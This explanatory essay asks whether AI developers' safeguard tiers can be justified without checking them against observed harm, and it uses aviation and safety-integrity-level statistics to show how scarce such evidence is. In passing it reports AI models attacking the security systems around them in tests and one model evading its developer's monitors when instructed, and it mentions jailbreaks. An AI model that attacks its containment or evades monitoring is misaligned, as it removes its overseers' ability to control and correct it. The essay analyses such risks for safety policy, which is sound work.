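# Can tiered AI safeguards be justified without calibrating them against outcomes?

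## What safeguard tiers are and what calibrating them would mean

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sort their AI models by how dangerous the models' abilities could be, and apply stronger protections to the more dangerous ones. Their main concerns are models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks, or speed up AI development. A safeguard tier is a named level of required protections that a developer assigns to a model based on its capabilities or the harm it could enable. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model requires a higher tier.

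As safeguards, developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, limit who may use the riskiest functions, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. No developer has shown, from harm observed in the world, how much each tier reduces the risk.

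### How a model gets its tier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail. It starts from a threat model, an account of how a particular severe harm could come about. "Severe" here means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Then:

1. Testers run automated evaluations on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available software around it, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each evaluation has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold.
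2. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed. The scores inform the decision without settling it. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials.
3. If the model has crossed, staff list the ways the harm could happen in the planned release and choose safeguards against each. For every safeguard they pick a way to measure its efficacy and a minimum result.
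4. They write this up with an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

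OpenAI still applied these 2025 thresholds in September 2026, although a month earlier, after a security incident, it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. On September 1, it named Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra could find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks.

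Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. The ASL-3 design, which Anthropic (2026) still describes on its policy page, has four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of past conversations, and rapid response to newly found jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse).

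In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped specifying escalating higher tiers, having found fixed lists of controls too rigid. The ASL labels survive as names for protections already in place. For more capable models there are still thresholds, but a different kind of requirement goes with them. Version 3.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), names four:

- help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
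- help for expert-backed teams in making novel ones;
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit high-stakes sabotage;
- AI systems that automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams.

Anthropic recommends that, at each threshold, a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally. It lists its own, more modest plans separately. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which analyses the risk that remains after its mitigations. Version 3.3 of its policy revised the threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, as current.

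Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels as the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody added protections. The company pairs these levels with recommended security against theft of the model's weights. Before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the levels, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

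Deciding whether any of these thresholds has been met takes judgment as well as measurement. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the determination rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observation of current models. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a forecast. METR, an outside evaluator, had earlier agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

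### Outcome calibration

Outcome calibration means comparing the risk reduction a tier is supposed to give with the harm rates observed in use, and correcting the tier accordingly. Suppose a developer offers the same model under two tiers to two similar groups of users, and estimates that each group would cause 100 serious incidents a year without safeguards.

| Tier | Predicted reduction | Predicted incidents per year | Observed incidents per year | Corrected reduction |
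|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50% | 50 | 40 | 60% |
| Higher | 99% | 1 | 10 | 90% |

The lower tier did a little better than its developer expected, but the higher tier let through ten times as much harm as predicted. A developer who calibrates would stop calling it a 99% tier and would either strengthen it or stop using it for models that need a 99% reduction.

If *b* is the harm a model would cause with no safeguards and *r* is the share of that harm the tier removes, the residual harm is *b*(1 − *r*). We can observe only the residual harm, so calculating *r* requires *b*, which is an estimate in the example.

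Calibration is harder in real regimes because they apply the stronger tier to the more dangerous model. If the model under the higher tier has a *b* of 1,000 instead of 100, the same 90% reduction leaves 100 incidents, compared with 40 under the lower tier. Someone who compared only these counts would conclude that the better safeguards were worse. Calibration therefore has to separate the effect of the safeguards from the capabilities of the model.

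Calibration also needs a record of which safeguards were running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in filtering. Anyone who attributed an absence of harm in those conversations to the filters would have been wrong, because the filters were off.

Developers also use "calibrate" in other senses. OpenAI plans to keep calibrating Astra's safeguards so that they interrupt legitimate work less often. Anthropic writes of security requirements calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers, which is an assumption about adversaries. Both are sensible, but neither involves comparing a tier's predicted effect on harm with the harm that followed.

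### Three claims that a tier can carry

When a developer puts a model in a tier, it may be claiming any of the following:

- **Ordering:** the higher tier lowers risk more than the lower tier does.
- **Size:** the tier lowers risk by a stated amount, such as 99%.
- **Sufficiency:** the risk left over is acceptable.

In the invented example, the ordering claim holds because 90% is more than 60%, but the size claim for the higher tier fails. The sufficiency claim depends on the maximum acceptable harm, which the table does not include. The higher tier is sufficient if the limit is 20 incidents a year, but not if it is 5. Incident data cannot set that limit, because it is a judgment about how much harm people should have to tolerate.

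Exact sizes for both tiers would settle their order. Apart from that, evidence for one claim carries over to the others surprisingly badly.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is decent evidence that Astra is better protected, at least for this one layer, but much weaker evidence of how much better. The failure rate per request fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But if an attacker can try ten times, each try is independent, and no other safeguard steps in, at least one attempt succeeds more than 99% of the time against the older model and about six times in ten against the newer one. That is less than a twofold improvement, and it doesn't account for how often a successful jailbreak leads to an attack. OpenAI does have other layers, so these are not estimates of real break-in rates, but they show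 how much an improvement in a test score can differ from the reduction in harm.

Sufficiency can also hold without a size claim. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If that was right, the residual risk was acceptable because *b* was small, almost regardless of what the safeguards did. Conversely, a size claim can hold without sufficiency, since a tier that removes 99% of the harm still leaves 100 incidents if the model would otherwise have caused 10,000.

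Of the three claims, sufficiency is the one developers most need and state least precisely. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI's High standard amounts to requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, which would be the right requirement for any dangerous model, so the reader learns nothing about this one. The objection is fair to the standard itself, although OpenAI adds examples of safeguards and of ways to test them. Anthropic uses graded terms in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argues through numbered claims that expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is "low", and that catastrophic harm from certain other kinds is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader can dispute these terms but would struggle to say how many incidents would prove them wrong.

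The limit can also move. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor. The same safeguards could then go from insufficient to sufficient without becoming any better at stopping harm.

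### Requiring safeguards and permitting release

A developer can use a tier to require safeguards for a model that may be dangerous. It can also use a tier to permit the release of a dangerous model that has those safeguards.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 mostly as a precaution. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic science training build weapons, though it had not established that the model could. A decision like that only requires believing that the protections help enough to justify their drawbacks.

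Astra is the clearest example of safeguards being used to permit a release. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and released the model on September 3 after concluding that the protections sufficiently minimized the risk. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions.

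OpenAI's published case for that decision rests largely on comparisons with the previous model. Besides the refusal rates, OpenAI reported tests designed to induce a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that *r* rose. But *b* also rose, which is why the model was Critical, and comparing refusal rates and attack rates cannot show which rose faster. OpenAI's conclusion may well be correct, but it relies on judgment at the step where the release needed a claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

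Using a tier to permit a release needs stronger support than using it to add protections to a release that would happen anyway, because overrating the tier has worse consequences. Suppose a tier does half of what its developer believes. If the developer was going to release the model anyway, users and bystanders still get half the expected benefit. If the developer released the model only because of the tier, a correct assessment would have prevented all the harm that follows.

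The rule "No release unless the safeguards are in place" only forbids release without them. In practice, it becomes a permission once people inside the company, or its regulators and customers, treat having the safeguards as reason enough to release. A developer can resist this change. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

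### The disagreement

Defenders of uncalibrated tiers argue that safeguards have to come before outcome data. Nobody wants to observe the harms in question even once, and OpenAI notes in its framework that significant safeguards may be needed against "harms that have never been realized". Until there are data, defenders say, a tier can be justified by knowledge of how its safeguards work, expert judgment, and structured safety arguments. Engineers did something similar when they graded safety equipment by safety integrity levels, which pair a target rate of dangerous failure with prescribed development methods.

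Critics answer that a safeguard's grade stops being a measurement if no result can lower it. They argue that staff learn to satisfy the tier and the paperwork grows, until after some years nobody can say whether the protections work, only which tier they meet. On this view the tiers become a ritual, which is dangerous because people still use them to make release decisions.

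## Why harm data are too scarce to test the highest tiers

Defenders of uncalibrated tiers start from the premise that catastrophes are very rare. Even if everyone were willing to wait and see, too few would occur to evaluate a safeguard while the results were still useful.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that, with a given tier in force, catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of *h* a year. The chance of *T* years without one is then e^(−*hT*), which falls to 5% when *hT* is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/*T*, *T* years would pass without a catastrophe less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*T* the 95% upper limit on the rate.

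Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out rates above one a year with 95% confidence, and 30 years rule out rates above one a decade. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1% takes 300 years. At 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6 and the wait becomes 460 years.

AI safeguards have been in place for much less time than that. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so by December 2026 a record of no catastrophes under them would rule out only rates above about two a year. For Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the limit would be about twelve a year. Hardly anyone expected monthly catastrophes, so a clean record this short provides almost no evidence about the risks people worry about.

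A developer with ten times as many conversations can put a limit ten times lower on the risk per conversation, but it also runs that risk ten times as often, so the limit on the total rate stays the same. After one year without a catastrophe, that limit is three catastrophes a year, whether the developer has a million users or a billion.

Even 300 years without recorded harm would only put an upper limit on the residual risk, and would not show whether the safeguard worked or nobody seriously tried to misuse the model. Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, warns that zero recorded events do not show a treatment to be harmless, and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

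*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) estimates, from rough assumptions about use, that Therac-25 radiation therapy machines had run for about 50,000 hours without a failure by June 2, 1985. The next day, a patient received a massive overdose, the first of at least six such incidents. By the rule above, 50,000 hours without a failure exclude only rates above six per 100,000 hours. By January 1987, the machines had run for roughly 100,000 hours and six incidents had occurred.

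### Telling two tiers apart

The 3/*T* limit can test a sufficiency claim, but an ordering claim needs a comparison between tiers, which usually takes longer.

Let one tier allow *x* catastrophes a year and a higher tier *y*, and run each for *T* years. The expected gap between the two counts is (*x* − *y*)*T*, and chance makes the gap vary with a standard deviation of about √((*x* + *y*)*T*). In a one-sided test at the 5% level, we call the higher tier better only if the observed gap exceeds 1.64 standard deviations, which would happen by luck one time in twenty if the tiers were equally good. We also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For that, the expected gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or about 2.49 in all. Solving for *T* gives:

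*T* ≈ 6.2 × (*x* + *y*) / (*x* − *y*)²

Bosomprah (2013), in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, presents the same formula for vaccine trials, with stricter error rates that raise the 6.2 to 10.5. Here is what the laxer version implies for a higher tier that halves the harm:

| Incidents per year, lower tier | Incidents per year, higher tier | Years needed under each tier | Incidents expected in total |
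|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.37 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37 | 56 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 3,700 | 56 |

The last column is the same in every row because detecting a halving of the incident rate takes about 56 incidents, however slowly they arrive. A very large study can therefore still be uninformative. Bosomprah gives the example of a trial that follows 6,000 children for a year, half of them vaccinated. If only about 20 of the unvaccinated children are likely to get malaria, the trial counts as small, because the children who stay well provide almost no information about the vaccine. For AI, about 56 catastrophes would have to occur before anyone could tell whether the higher tier was any better.

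Smaller improvements take longer to detect. If the higher tier cuts the rate from 1 catastrophe a year to 0.8, detecting the difference would take about 280 years under each tier, with about 500 catastrophes in total. Large improvements are easier to detect but still take too long. Even if a tier removed 99% of a yearly risk of 1%, showing that it had any effect would take over 600 years with the tier and over 600 without it. Showing that the reduction was 99% rather than 90% would take even longer.

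### The same numbers in aviation

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. US and European regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all the aircraft of a type. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) explains how to convert this requirement into a failure rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years log about ten million hours. If each aircraft has a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, each type of failure can be allowed only about once in a billion hours.

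Supporting that figure with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or around 500,000 years, but the whole fleet will fly only ten million hours in its lifetime. A fleet's lifetime will always be too short to confirm a target of no catastrophes during that period, and the same problem applies to a safeguard tier meant to prevent every catastrophe.

The best-known calculation is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on continuous test, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly cite the same figure in *Software safety* (2010) for a rate of one in a billion per hour, which is also correct if only one copy is tested. One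 failure is too little evidence to judge a rate, and a test with tolerable error rates would need three, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

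Engineers also could not demonstrate very low failure rates by combining several imperfect programs and multiplying their failure rates. Three separately written programs that vote on an answer might each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the programmers made some of the same mistakes, the true rate might be ten times in 100 million hours, and it would take over a thousand years of testing to find out. Knight and Leveson had already tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent ones would have. Anthropic's ASL-3 design also has several layers, and multiplying their failure rates would require the same assumption.

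Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined testing, repair, redundancy and good engineering practice as grounds for a reliability claim. Combining them supported stronger claims than any one alone, but even those claims fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. That left society to choose whether to forgo systems with such requirements, deploy them with limited confidence, or set a less demanding requirement and openly defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

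Thomas (2003) went further in an earlier talk, *Issues in Safety Assurance*, arguing that even enormous amounts of testing are unlikely to demonstrate a failure rate better than one in 10,000 hours. Standards required rates 10,000 times lower, and engineers claimed to have evidence of them. He wanted regulators to stop requiring such claims and engineers to stop making them. He thought the impossible targets did harm because engineers who could not show that a system was safe enough put their effort into satisfying the standard instead.

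### Why AI is harder

Thomas adds in his 2017 lecture that anyone calculating a failure rate from past operation must first show that future inputs will be distributed like past ones, that operators caught and recorded every dangerous failure, and that nobody changed the software. AI developers routinely break the last condition by replacing their models within weeks or months. Schäbe and Braband would usually count a component as a different one after a bug fix, and a new model is a much bigger change. Developers also change their policies, so they keep having to start the operating record again.

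Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the past and future distributions of inputs must be identical, not merely similar. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but its greater horizontal acceleration crashed the main and back-up computers on its first flight in 1996. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe software that stops doing its critical job when one particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. A log of ordinary use would not contain that combination, so the client could record any number of hours without failure and still be wrong about the next one.

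A jailbreak is like that combination of inputs, except that people deliberately search for it. Misusers also adapt to safeguards, so a filter that stopped last year's attacks may fail against this year's.

Exposures to an AI model are not independent either. A model's users all interact with the same weights, usually behind the same filters, so one published jailbreak may work for everybody. If each successful method leads to ten incidents, those ten count as only one observation, and the 37 years in the table become 370.

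### What scarcity excuses

This arithmetic holds for catastrophes but not for common harms. In the invented example of outcome calibration, it would take about four months to distinguish a tier that allows 40 incidents a year from one that allows 10. If a developer's tiers are also supposed to reduce fraud or small break-ins, rarity does not excuse it from comparing the rates. The developer would have to find out about the incidents and trace them to a model, which is difficult but does not take centuries. Good results against common harms would not show that a tier can stop an expert team with a novel weapon, but bad results would still be a warning, as would a rise in near misses.

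No feasible record can confirm that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1%, but a single catastrophe in the first year would be strong evidence against that claim, because it would have had less than a 1% chance of happening if the claim were true. Thomas wanted operators to use such early evidence without waiting for an accident. He argued that they should withdraw and reassess a protection system if it has to act much more often than was assumed in its safety case.

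Engineers have sometimes avoided the problem by claiming lower reliability. The software in the primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, which Thomas considers feasible to demonstrate. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's tables, demonstrating it with 99% confidence takes 4,600 demands without a failure. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions whether critical software needs extreme reliability targets. If other protections stop most failures from becoming accidents, and engineers repair each fault after it causes a failure, the expected number of accidents may be tolerable even if the software misses those targets. This approach works as long as people can survive the early failures and learn from them, so it suits the lower tiers better than the highest.

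An AI developer could make a similarly modest claim, for example that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 requests of a specified kind, and test it in an afternoon. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, notes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the tests are realistic and their results are scored correctly. Even an accurate miss rate would not show how often the missed requests lead to harm.

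Littlewood and Strigini found that others had used their argument to defend aviation authorities for certifying software without demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion, on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini rightly disagree, because being unable to test software is not evidence that it would have passed. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and they wanted engineers to extend it by designing systems that are easier to test and by collecting data on which methods work.

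Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how little assurance an unchecked safety claim can provide. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident rate of at most one in ten million flights, but the other 10% crash once in a hundred flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand per flight, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. Long operation without surprises would gradually lower that risk.

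The same reasoning applies to a safeguard tier. If a developer is 90% sure that a tier removes 99% of the harm and thinks there is a 10% chance that it removes only half, it should expect 5.9% of the original harm to remain, not 1%. Strengthening the tier until it removes 99.9% when it works as intended would only lower this to 5.1%. Halving the chance that the developer is wrong about the tier would lower it to about 3.5%.

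## What safety integrity levels promised and what their record shows

Engineers who could not measure very low failure rates still had to decide how carefully to build each piece of safety equipment. Many of them used safety integrity levels, or SILs, which defenders of uncalibrated AI tiers cite as a precedent. SILs have been in use much longer than AI tiers, so we can ask whether equipment at the higher levels fails less often.

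### A failure rate and a list of methods

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold band of dangerous failure rates. It has one set of bands for equipment that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, and another for equipment that works continuously or often. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) reproduces both sets.

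| Level | Failures per demand, rarely used equipment | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Failure-free hours needed, continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
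| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

The last column comes from an annex to the standard, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reprint in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Its figures apply the 3/*T* rule at 95% confidence to the stricter end of each band. A single device would need about 340 years to accumulate three million hours, which is why Thomas thought testing could not reasonably assure even SIL 1.

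To see how engineers choose a level, suppose a vessel in a chemical plant overheats once a year and will explode unless a shutdown system works. If the owner will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown system may fail once in 5,000 demands, which makes it SIL 3. As Redmill warns, this calculation assumes the plant and the shutdown system fail independently. The engineers then look up SIL 3 in another set of tables, which recommend methods for developing the system. SIL 1 requires ordinary good practice, such as documented decisions, thorough testing and independent assessment. Higher levels require more rigour, and the recommended techniques include formal proof and static analysis, which means examining code without running it.

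Safety integrity levels were tied to software development methods before they were tied to failure rates. *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the idea to guidelines from the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Engineers can often estimate from past use how fast hardware wears out. Software failures come from mistakes in specification or design, and engineers call them systematic failures. The prevailing view was that nobody could put a probability on such mistakes, so the guidelines used a level instead. The level described how well the safety function had to work and identified a suitable set of software development methods.

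IEC 61508 then attached failure rates to the levels, which people had originally adopted because they had no number for software failures. Each rate applies to the whole safety function, but Bishop points out that this implies both that the software must not fail more often than that and that the recommended methods will achieve this.

According to Redmill, the people who wrote the standards thought numerical rates would become useful for software if measurement improved. Until then, the rates would mainly determine how rigorous development had to be, while also giving different industries a common reference.

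SILs have the same double meaning in European railway standards. The standards match each SIL with a failure rate, but engineers count only random hardware failures when showing that they have met it. The prescribed methods are supposed to deal with systematic failures. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, objects that if design mistakes cause too many failures, the equipment has missed its safety target, whether or not anyone counts them. He also notes that the railway software standard prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2. The failure rates within each pair differ by a factor of ten, which identical software measures cannot explain.

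### Levels without a rate

In aviation, by contrast, DO-178B, a 1992 standard for airborne software, assigns a level according to how bad the consequences of a failure would be, with Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how independent the people who check their work must be. But according to the standard, as quoted by Habli and colleagues, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". DO-178C, which replaced it in 2011, kept the disclaimer. Daniels and Tudor add that its authors had no confidence in the available methods for predicting reliability from measurements of the development process.

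In the terms used for AI tiers, a SIL involves a size claim, while a DO-178B level involves at most an ordering claim. Engineers adding up the risks of a whole aircraft therefore have failure rates for the hardware but none for the software. This is inconvenient, but entering a target rate for the software would not show how often it fails.

Other standards were cautious in different ways. Redmill says a UK motor industry guideline used phrases like "extremely improbable" because nobody could measure such low software failure rates with confidence. A UK defence standard let engineers claim only that the failure of a SIL 4 function was "remote", however good the function looked. They needed a second function to reduce a probable catastrophe to "improbable".

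Current AI tiers are closer to DO-178B than to IEC 61508, because developers do not usually state a target rate of harm for a tier.

### Do higher levels fail less often?

Redmill doubted that following the methods for a SIL was enough to achieve it. The committees had chosen those methods by "value judgements" about what would support a reasonable claim. Even careful developers who used all of them might miss the target, and if they met it, they could not normally prove it. He repeated Hamilton and Rees's warning against a tempting but false argument: the customer needed a SIL 3 system, I followed the SIL 3 process, therefore I have built a SIL 3 system. Someone still has to assess the evidence that the process produces. That evidence is usually too weak to establish the failure rate, although Redmill thought it increased confidence in the software.

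McDermid (2001) went further in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* and questioned whether risk really varies with level. Habli and colleagues quote his conclusion that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. A system of levels needs at least this ordering to hold. "At minimum the assumption seems questionable," McDermid wrote, though he acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive.

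The most direct comparison came from avionics. German (2003) reported in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* that static analysis had found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software, although Level A requires a much more demanding form of test coverage. Thomas used German's data in his 2003 talk to argue that higher-level practices had not affected the defect rate. Anomaly rates ranged from one per 6 to 60 lines of C to one per 250 lines of SPARK, a language designed for mathematical checking. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

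These data turned out to be poor evidence about the levels. Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, wrote on a safety engineers' mailing list that he had led one of the analysis teams in about 1996, and that most of the code had not yet gone through DO-178B verification when the teams saw it. The teams counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents as anomalies. In the worst program, with 500 anomalies per thousand lines, the design did not match the requirements and the code did not match the design. A single contractor had written it for a supplier with no experience of safety-critical software, and a certification reviewer later rejected it. Thomas wrote in the same exchange that German's article had certainly misled him.

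The timing is the more serious problem. Level A's extra test coverage is part of verification, so an analysis of mostly unverified code could not show whether it helped, and the ordering claim is still open. Daniels thinks the data do support a different comparison. The SPARK program had fewer defects than the average program in Ada, the language SPARK derives from, and the average Ada program had fewer than the average C program. This is weak evidence because the sample had only one SPARK program, but it concerns a specific method, which is easier to test than a whole level.

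Ladkin (2005) was similarly sceptical about process in *Taking Software Seriously*, writing that nobody had ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and the quality of the product. But he thought rigorous mathematical methods demonstrably eliminated whole classes of errors. Thomas argued that the methods which reduce defects also save money, because avoiding an error is cheaper than finding and fixing it later. If so, developers should use them at every level, and there is less reason to have levels.

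### A SIL 1 project that missed its band

Bishop's central objection to IEC 61508 is that its link between recommended methods and target failure rates has no technical basis. He thought a link could hold at best on average, and that people abused the standard when they claimed the target rate solely because they had followed the methods.

He tried to connect the two through the number of faults in a program, using a formula from his earlier work with Bloomfield. Suppose testers run the program for *T* hours under realistic conditions and fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. They will almost certainly find a fault that shows up often, and a fault that hardly ever shows up adds little to the failure rate. The worst case is a fault in between, which would cause a failure about once every *T* hours. It has a 37% chance of surviving the test, so on average it adds 1/(*eT*) to the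 failure rate afterwards, where *e* is about 2.718. If the program had *N* faults when the test began, its failure rate λ at the end is therefore at most:

λ ≤ *N* / (*eT*)

With a test of 10,000 hours, this limit falls within SIL 1 only if *N* is at most 0.27 dangerous faults. Bishop interprets a fraction of a fault as a probability, so there must be about a 73% chance that the software contains no dangerous faults. For SIL 4, the chance must be 99.97%.

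Each step up the scale requires ten times fewer dangerous faults, so SIL 4 requires a thousand times fewer than SIL 1. Bishop thought this partly justified the increasing rigour of the standard, but said it was hard to determine how much the extra techniques would achieve. Ladkin put current good practice at just under one defect per thousand lines of delivered code, and one of the best projects he knew of had 0.04, roughly 25 times fewer. Dangerous faults might fall faster than faults in general, but a thousandfold reduction is a lot to assume.

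Bishop then applied the formula to a real, anonymised project that had followed a SIL 1 process. The developers found 800 faults in its 200,000 lines of new code, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in discoveries, Bishop estimated that 20 to 40 faults remained when the final tests began, including one or two dangerous ones. With 1,060 hours of final tests, the formula gives a worst-case average of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires at least 100,000 hours, which is about 35 to 70 times as long.

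The formula gives a worst case, so the true figure could be better. Bishop mentions empirical arguments that it would be better by no more than a factor of ten, which gives 29,000 hours at most. The equipment then ran for another 3,000 hours, and seven more faults appeared, none of them dangerous. That is too short to settle the question, because by the 3/*T* rule it rules out only dangerous failure rates above one per 1,000 hours. Bishop also tried assuming that 3% of failures were dangerous, since 3% of the faults were, and got about 14,000 hours. Even with that assumption, which he called quite unjustifiable, the result was well outside SIL 1.

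This is one project, and the result depends on an estimate of one or two hidden faults. But Bishop thought its data were fairly typical of SIL 1 developments, and he gives a general reason to expect the problem. The number of faults tends to grow in proportion to the length of a program. A process that leaves three faults in 1,000 lines might leave 3,000 in a million, so the same methods cannot guarantee the same failure rate for both programs. He calculated that the same process could have met the SIL 1 target, given a 10,000-hour test, if the project had needed only 10,000 lines.

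The system still met its actual safety requirements despite the shortfall, because other protections stopped most of its dangerous failures from causing harm. So the size claim probably failed while the sufficiency claim held. Bishop could make the comparison only because SIL 1 set a numerical target for the project, unlike OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

### Railway signalling at SIL 4

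Short's study of railway signalling is the most ambitious attempt to check a SIL against operating experience. He says the original belief that SIL 4 methods would achieve SIL 4 failure rates was an expert opinion, which the railway industry endorsed when there was far too little operating evidence to test it. He thought three decades of use might have provided enough evidence to do so.

Short estimated the operating hours of two kinds of SIL 4 equipment: interlockings, which prevent signals and points from being set for conflicting train movements, and onboard units, which supervise trains under the European control system. Using manufacturers' data sheets and an industry association's statistics, he arrived at 410 million hours for four types of interlocking and 300 million for the onboard units. The onboard figure is a third of the raw total, because trains do not run all day and some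 of the units were still on order. The two figures add up to 710 million hours, or about 81,000 years.

He knew of no accident that an unsafe failure of SIL 4 signalling had caused, and he was confident that one would have become public. To get a cautious limit, he calculated as if there had been one accident, which gives 1.4 accidents per billion hours. (The 3/*T* rule would give a limit three times as high.)

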